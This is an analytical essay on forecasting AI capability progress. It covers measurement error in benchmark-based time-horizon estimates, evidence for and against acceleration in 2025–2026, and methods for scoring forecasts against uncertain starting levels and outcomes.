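| 2 years | 9 | 120 days | × 2.9 | 0.52 |
| 1 year | 5 | 102 days | × 6.1 | 0.63 |

With only a year of data, overestimating the starting level by a factor of two makes the forecast too high by a factor of six. The correlations are close to the 0.5 used in the earlier illustration of forecast variance. They assume that every model has the same measurement error, and would be higher if the newest model had the largest error, as it usually does.

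The two most recent data points can give a misleading rate of progress, as Claude Opus 4.6 shows. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 870 minutes, which akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated was 1.95 times what an exponential fit to all the data predicted. Growth from GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, implied a doubling time of 49 days, which akimakimov took as a sign that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough.

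That conclusion is too strong, because akimakimov also puts the result only 1.43 standard deviations above the line. METR's corrected estimate gives Opus 4.6 twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which implies a doubling time of 56 days. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the top of its interval, the doubling time was 16 days, and if it was at the bottom, there was no growth. The doubling time fitted to data since 2023 barely changed, from 131 to 129 days.

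### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

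Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. Most of the others bent upwards, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the predictions, added one more observation and repeated. Before running the test, Epoch chose prediction error up to six months ahead as its main criterion. It also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve predicted best, and prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

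On three of the measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

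The three positive results are not fully independent, because the mathematics index uses some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, that also feed into the ECI. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that agree six months ahead can differ greatly after two years, so the test supports an acceleration around 2024 but does not establish which curve to extend.

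Estimates of when progress sped up, and by how much, also vary. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The ECI's growth sped up five months before the first reasoning models, so they can't fully explain the change unless the April date is wrong.

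Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models.

### How long a new acceleration would take to detect

Ho and colleagues simulated how quickly an acceleration in AI capabilities could be detected from benchmark scores. They generated models whose capabilities rose steadily and then faster, along with benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. They estimated capabilities from the resulting scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for frontier models, with the date of the bend estimated as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a set ratio.

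With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

Such quick detection came with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method would certainly detect it. After an alarm, the chance is:

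0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) = 40%

An alarm should therefore prompt the analyst to look for other evidence, as Ho and colleagues also recommend. On real data, their method found that the slope became 1.95 times as steep after April 2024, just below their threshold of two.

Detecting a change in the rate of progress late adds only a limited error to an estimate of current capabilities. If the ECI's growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and nobody noticed for three months, an estimate of the frontier would be 3.5 points too low, about the same as the error already in Claude Fable 5's score. A forecast for a year later that kept the old rate would be too low by another 14 points. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low.

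Smaller accelerations take much longer to confirm. Since August 2025, record-setting ECI scores have come about every six weeks and scattered by about one point around a straight line. If that frequency and scatter continued and progress sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, the measured rate would take about four months to reach two standard errors above the old rate. If progress sped up to only 16.4 points a year, it would take about a year. Reporting lags would lengthen both times.

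### The dispute over 2026

Public data give reasonable support to a steady trend since 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a rate of 16.4 points a year for OpenAI's internal index. This looks faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, but most of the difference comes from its starting date of August 2025. A line through Epoch AI's record scores from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 16.7 points a year.

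The 95% interval around 16.7 points a year runs from 13.5 to 19.8, so the data are compatible with no change from 14. The four records from February to June 2026 alone give 18.6, but with an interval from 3 to 34, which includes both a steady trend and a doubling of the rate.

The evidence for a further acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate rests partly on unreleased models, which weaken the case for a single jump at Mythos. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires that overall capabilities improve, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI automating that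 research.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the rate of progress will keep rising and any straight-line projection will soon be too low. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR was not confident in that conclusion.

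OpenAI has published another kind of evidence, its models' log-perplexity after pretraining, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It began improving again with GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and another for the next internal model.

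If pretraining is again driving progress alongside reinforcement learning, total progress could speed up. But perplexity does not measure the effects of later training, and perplexity scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Toby Ord, quoted by thezvi, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text. So far, OpenAI's capabilities index has not risen at close to twice its previous rate.

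People who accept that Anthropic has sped up still disagree about the cause. Imas and Garicano credit much of the gain to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though Naam notes that their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress would slow when companies could no longer increase spending so quickly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related argument about the computing power used for research. Researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand it in step with AI's help. Tadepalli uses an equation proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

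software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling effective labour alone raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles it. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. This is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can run more experiments without training a larger model. The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If AI's help made the extra compute worth buying, AI is still indirectly responsible for that part of the gain.

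Progress could also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at the same pace for only one or two years at most. That period is now ending, but public ECI scores up to June 2026 show no slowdown.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks rank models without measuring the distances between them. This objection applies to every side of this dispute. Forecasters can still ask whether the ECI itself will rise faster, which is all they need to predict future ECI scores.

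The best-supported range for the rate of progress at the public frontier is 14 to 17 ECI points a year. The case for a much higher rate is strongest for Anthropic's internal models, but outsiders can't yet check it.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

Public ECI scores over the next year will help distinguish steady progress from faster progress. From Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, a steady 14 points a year would lead to about 176 in June 2027, while twice that rate would lead to about 190, a difference several times the usual measurement error. Anthropic's public releases will provide an earlier test. If the models that METR saw inside the company still follow the faster trend when outsiders score them, the case for a single jump at Mythos will fail.

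METR could run older models on the TH2 tasks and fit separate trend lines for the periods before and after October 2025. A shorter doubling time in the later period would then be hard to attribute to a change of tasks, though METR would need several models in each period.

Outsiders need figures for research compute and spending, as well as capability, to separate the causes. If spending growth slowed and capabilities kept rising at the faster rate, the explanation based on inputs would be much weaker. Imas and Garicano's account would be more plausible if capability growth slowed along with spending growth.

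Results on skills that models are trained on less heavily would show how general any acceleration is. Progress on WeirdML V2 had not sped up by April, and in METR's November tests models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. Faster progress on those tasks would be hard to explain by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

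## Scoring forecasts when the starting point and the outcome are uncertain

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, the best that METR had published. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March.

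The median expert predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.18 doublings. Before the survey opened, the figure had already risen from 1.5 to 3.1 hours, which is 1.05 doublings, or 89% of the predicted rise. The superforecasters' median implied a further rise of 0.18 doublings over the rest of the year, and the public's median was below the 3.1 hours already reached.

An analyst can re-run the forecast by keeping the predicted growth and replacing the starting level. Starting from 3.1 hours, the predicted 1.18 doublings give 7 hours, about twice the original forecast. If the best 80% horizon at the end of the year were 8 hours, the expert median would be 1.23 doublings too low, with 1.05 coming from the starting level and 0.19 from growth.

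That split assumes the experts started from 1.5 hours. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so some may have expected a high result and counted it as part of the year's growth. Their nowcast error would then be smaller and their growth error larger, even though their year-end forecast was the same. The institute could have distinguished these cases by asking each expert to estimate the best horizon at the time as well as the year-end one.

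One survey also can't show that forecasters usually start too low. Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and without it the 1.5-hour figure might have been close to right. A larger panel would not have helped, because everyone saw the same baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had also concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but both surveys draw on the same panel.

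The institute's question asks for the longest horizon "achieved by the end of 2026". A model might achieve a horizon when its developer finishes it, when its developer releases it, or when METR publishes the result. The institute compared Mythos Preview with the forecasts although the model never had a general release, which suggests that the institute was not limiting the question to generally released models. The wording leaves unclear whether a model released in December and measured the following February would count.

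A stale baseline matters less for another of the survey's questions, the year in which AI will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would take about ten months to grow from 1.5 hours to eight, or about six months from 3.1 hours. The old baseline therefore accounts for about four months of a gap of several years. The experts must have expected much slower growth than METR's trend, or doubted that the trend would last.

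### Predictions made for 2025

Errors in an earlier survey are easier to trace because revised starting figures are available. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. In the table, the figures in brackets are the starting levels after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 or, for revenue, Epoch's later estimate.

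| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
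| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn ($6.4bn) | $16bn | $30.4bn | 47% too low |

Revenue is not a capability, but it allows the cleanest split of forecast error between the starting figure and growth. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, although the forecasts were made around the end of the year. The forecast was 0.93 doublings too low, with 0.45 from the old starting figure and 0.48 from growth. This split assumes that forecasters used the survey's figure. Epoch similarly concludes that the old figure doesn't explain the whole error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Epoch also considered whether forecasters had confused annualised revenue with the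 year's total, but found that only two of 33 written explanations clearly did so.

The SWE-bench forecast was too high even though its original starting figure was too low. The median forecast implied a gain of 16 points from 71.7%, but the actual gain was 9. A forecaster who started from 55% must have expected an even larger gain, so the starting level can't explain the error. Either progress was slower than expected or the benchmark didn't capture all of it. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and the many models it had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI later criticized the benchmark's tests, which makes faulty problems harder to dismiss as an explanation.

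A forecast can have a small final error without a good method, as FrontierMath shows. Someone who predicted 40% from a starting point of 2% expected more than twice the growth that took place from 24%, but the errors in starting point and growth nearly cancelled. Anyone who predicted 40% from 24% was right about both. The median doesn't show how many people used each starting point.

The Cybench forecasts show no sign of an outdated baseline. Epoch found that some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. This second group was predicting what companies would publish, so an analyst who scores their forecasts as predictions about capability will misidentify which belief was wrong.

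The other two outcomes depended on which tests were run, by whom and when. After Epoch published the review, it raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of an unchanged forecast from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, so the near-perfect forecast could have been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff did worst on this benchmark because they predicted faster progress than the published score shows, but some of that apparent error may be due to missing tests.

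Individual forecasters' records can differ from the median. Cotra, who came third in the survey, made her predictions on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In Planned Obsolescence, she judges that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her starting figures were too low on the benchmarks where o3 set records, so she must have overestimated growth by enough to more than offset this.

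### How far reality trailed AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario. The project later described the pace as more like 75%, or nine months of the scenario per year.

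An average of this kind combines different types of error. The lowest component score, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that this score was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the level of uplift, rather than of its growth rate. The graders had compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their original estimate for April 2025, which they now considered too high.

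Suppose a forecaster believes that AI speeds up research by 12% and predicts that this will rise to 24% by the end of the period. The true speedup rises from 4% to 14%. Measured from the forecaster's mistaken starting point, the speedup has grown by 2 of the predicted 12 percentage points, a pace of 17%. Measured from the true starting point, it has grown by 10 points, a pace of 83%. The first score makes the forecast look like a failure, even though it was nearly right about growth.

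The AI Futures Project accepts that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. It blames a lack of good data, since when AI 2027 came out, METR had not yet published its study of how AI affected software developers' speed. The true uplift is still uncertain, so nobody can recalculate this part of the grade precisely. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, so progress was not slower than predicted on every measure.

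Late results may have affected the coding part. The grading stopped at the end of 2025, but METR did not publish its figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 until February 2026, although both models were released before the grading stopped. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added those models and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its forecasters then shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and another shortened it to 4.5. They explained that the trend was faster on METR's new task suite, that the new models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and that they had analysed the older data further. The first reason is a change in the measure, and the second is new evidence about progress. The forecasters did not say how much each reason contributed, and it is just as hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise from 65% to about 75%.

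By November, critics judged AI 2027 differently depending on which outcome they compared it with. thezvi read METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found that OpenAI's record on its own research tasks was far behind the scenario. Both judgements can be right, because the first concerns the rate of progress on benchmarks and the second concerns success at a company's daily work.

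Grading AI 2027's forecast for 2026 will require another choice, because the AI Futures Project has given two versions of what the scenario's pace implies for the 80% coding horizon at the end of the year. The scenario's original timelines model implies about three working weeks, and the project's newer model implies about a year. These figures are roughly four doublings apart, so a result between them could count as far ahead of schedule or far behind it, depending on which model is used.

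### A backtest of six methods

People's forecasts rarely reveal how they weighed the starting level against growth, but a formula does. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six formulas for predicting the scores of the best models. Each began with either a model's release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Some predicted a benchmark score directly. The rest first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it into a score:

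capability = c · date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e · capability + f)))

The constants c, d, e and f are fitted. One general measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the formulas on 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release order. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each formula to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

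| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 did best. But Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading public model had an Elo rating and many lacked the other scores. They predicted results for January 2026 with a simple setup and, where data allowed, with the best public setup.

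| Benchmark | Predicted, simple setup | Predicted, best setup | Outcome for 2025 in Epoch's review | Median forecast in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | 1.1 |

The formula did slightly better than the survey's median on SWE-bench and Cybench, with errors in the same direction, and much worse on RE-Bench. It also started about two months later than the survey. Three benchmarks are too few to determine whether people or formulas forecast more accurately.

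The starting level is a likely cause of the miss on RE-Bench. METR supplied those scores and said it had put little work into elicitation, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their prediction might be too low. Elicitation made a large difference on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one. Switching to the better setup moved the predicted date for a score of 90% from January 2028 to March 2026.

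The growth rate may also have been wrong. Most of the data predated reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues noted that their method ignored the gains from letting a model compute for longer on each question. The published scores don't separate this effect from that of better elicitation, because developers improved both during 2025.

The errors in the backtest are a poor guide to forecasts ten months ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also split the models by release date, so a fit meant to reproduce an early forecast may include scores that had not been published at the time. A stricter backtest would use only the results available on each simulated forecast date, as economists do with data vintages.

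They also gave 95% intervals for when the best systems would reach high scores. For 90% on SWE-bench with the best setup, the interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a month after the central estimate, though that result describes the existing frontier, not models on general sale. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in the first months of the interval, but this is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy because the interval was nearly eight years wide.

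### Release dates, publication dates and vintages

A forecast about the best model as of a certain date needs a rule for results published after that date. One example is a forecast that the best 50% time horizon will exceed four hours by 30 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but METR didn't publish its estimate of around 4 hours 49 minutes until 19 December (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). The best figure published by the end of November was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later raised the Opus 4.5 figure by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

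| Rule | Figure used | Over 4 hours by 30 November? | Over 5 hours by 30 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by 30 November | 2 h 42 min | Fails | Fails |
| Released by 30 November, first published figure | 4 h 49 min | Passes | Fails |
| Released by 30 November, figure of January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | Passes | Passes |

The four-hour forecast is correct if we date the model's ability from its release, but wrong if we date it from the publication of its evaluation, even though the model and its ability are the same. With a five-hour threshold, the result depends on which version of the estimate we use. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent estimates, so it could reverse the result again.

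Prediction markets have used both kinds of rule. In *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, a market on Manifold, people bet play money on whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. Traders put the chance at 86% on 19 April, less than three weeks before METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes. The market is decided by METR's estimate, so a margin of six minutes is enough for a yes, even though such a small margin is weak evidence that the true horizon exceeds three hours.

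Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* uses release dates instead. It counts models released by 31 August and allows two more months for METR to publish. Two months would have been enough for 10 of the 15 models in the earlier table of reporting lags. But METR published its next evaluations of public models after the spring on 20 November, nearly three weeks after that deadline. Read strictly, the question therefore excludes any horizon first published that day for a model released between April and August.

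A longer allowance would include more results but give METR more time to change its test. The question should therefore specify the suite and what happens if METR replaces it. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows an updated suite if it is a "clear successor" and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. METR's November suite includes more open-ended tasks, so traders could reasonably disagree about whether it qualifies. The old suite gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months for models since 2023, and the new one about 3.6. These rates fall under different answers in the market, and traders once gave each answer a 17% probability.

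Even the curve used to calculate a horizon can affect a forecast's score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to its model lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons. Equally good predictions of both could therefore appear too high for the 50% horizon and too low for the 80% horizon. Publishing the date, success rate, task suite and calculation method would prevent most such disputes.

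Cancelling a question when no figure appears is simple, but it can bias a forecaster's record. In an informal poll quoted on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, METR staff gave an average chance of 68% that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both forecasts assumed that METR would still report a comparable measure, and staff put the chance of a clear resolution at only about 60%. The strongest models are the most likely to exceed what a test can measure, so if scorers cancel those questions, the worst errors of forecasters who expected too little don't count against them. A scorer should at least report how many questions were cancelled and why, or name a second measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, before the forecasts begin.

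### Scoring against a range

Some results are published, but with wide intervals. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". A forecast of "more than eight hours" is correct when scored against the estimate of 12 hours, but the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the true horizon may have been shorter than eight hours. Treating each side of the interval as half of a normal curve on a logarithmic scale gives about an 82% chance that the horizon exceeded eight hours.

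For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. If p is the forecast and q is the chance that the event really happened, the expected score is:

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so only the distance between p and q affects their ranking. Suppose one forecaster said 70% and another said 99%. If the result is counted as a certain yes, they get 0.09 and 0.0001, and the confident forecaster scores much better. With q at 82%, they get 0.16 and 0.18, and the cautious forecaster scores slightly better. Scorers have to fix the rule for finding q beforehand, or they could choose one that suits a forecast they favour.

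Forecasts of a number need the same care. Let the forecast have a standard deviation of σ doublings and the measurement an error of τ. The gap between the forecast and the published figure should then have a standard deviation of:

√(σ² + τ²)

Suppose a forecaster predicts 16 hours with a σ of 0.5, and an evaluator publishes 40 hours with a τ of 1. The gap is 1.32 doublings. Using σ alone, that is 2.6 standard deviations, a miss that should happen less than once in a hundred forecasts. Including the measurement error τ, it is 1.2 standard deviations, and a good forecaster would miss by that much about a quarter of the time. Including τ is fair only if the forecast was of the true level, because a forecast of METR's published figure should already allow for METR's error.

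A result such as "at least 16 hours" needs a different calculation. The scorer can use the logarithm of the probability that each forecast assigned to 16 hours or more. With a standard deviation of one doubling, that probability is 34% for a forecast centred on 12 hours, 72% for one centred on 24 hours and nearly 100% for one centred on 200 hours. The 200-hour forecast scores best even if the true value is much lower, because a lower bound can only show that a forecast was too low. The scorer should treat such scores as provisional until a test with longer tasks supplies an upper limit.

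### How many results a test of calibration needs

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. Measurement error makes intervals contain the published result less often. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the true level and the measurement error have equal standard deviations (σ = τ), a well-calibrated 80% interval for the true level will contain the published figure only 64% of the time, so a scorer who ignored measurement error would wrongly judge the forecaster overconfident.

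Small samples are an even bigger problem. If a forecaster's 80% intervals really contain the result only half the time, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the first five will contain it, which would match or exceed the stated 80%. A scorer needs about 29 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting that someone's 80% intervals contain the result only 60% of the time.

AI forecasts rarely provide 29 independent results. A single strong model can set records on coding, mathematics and computer use in the same week, and one new task suite can move every horizon together. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as informative as this many independent ones:

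n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Ten results that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other give about as much information as 1.8 independent results, and a hundred give just under 2. Epoch AI notes that the five benchmarks in its review are also correlated, with scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld strongly tracking scores on the other three. Epoch also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark forecasts did little to settle their disagreement about when it will arrive.

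Forecasters could learn more by making predictions regularly over several years, on measures that don't all depend on coding. Each prediction would need to state a starting level and an uncertainty interval for it. Scorers could check the starting levels within months, once the delayed evaluation results came in, before the forecast outcomes were known.
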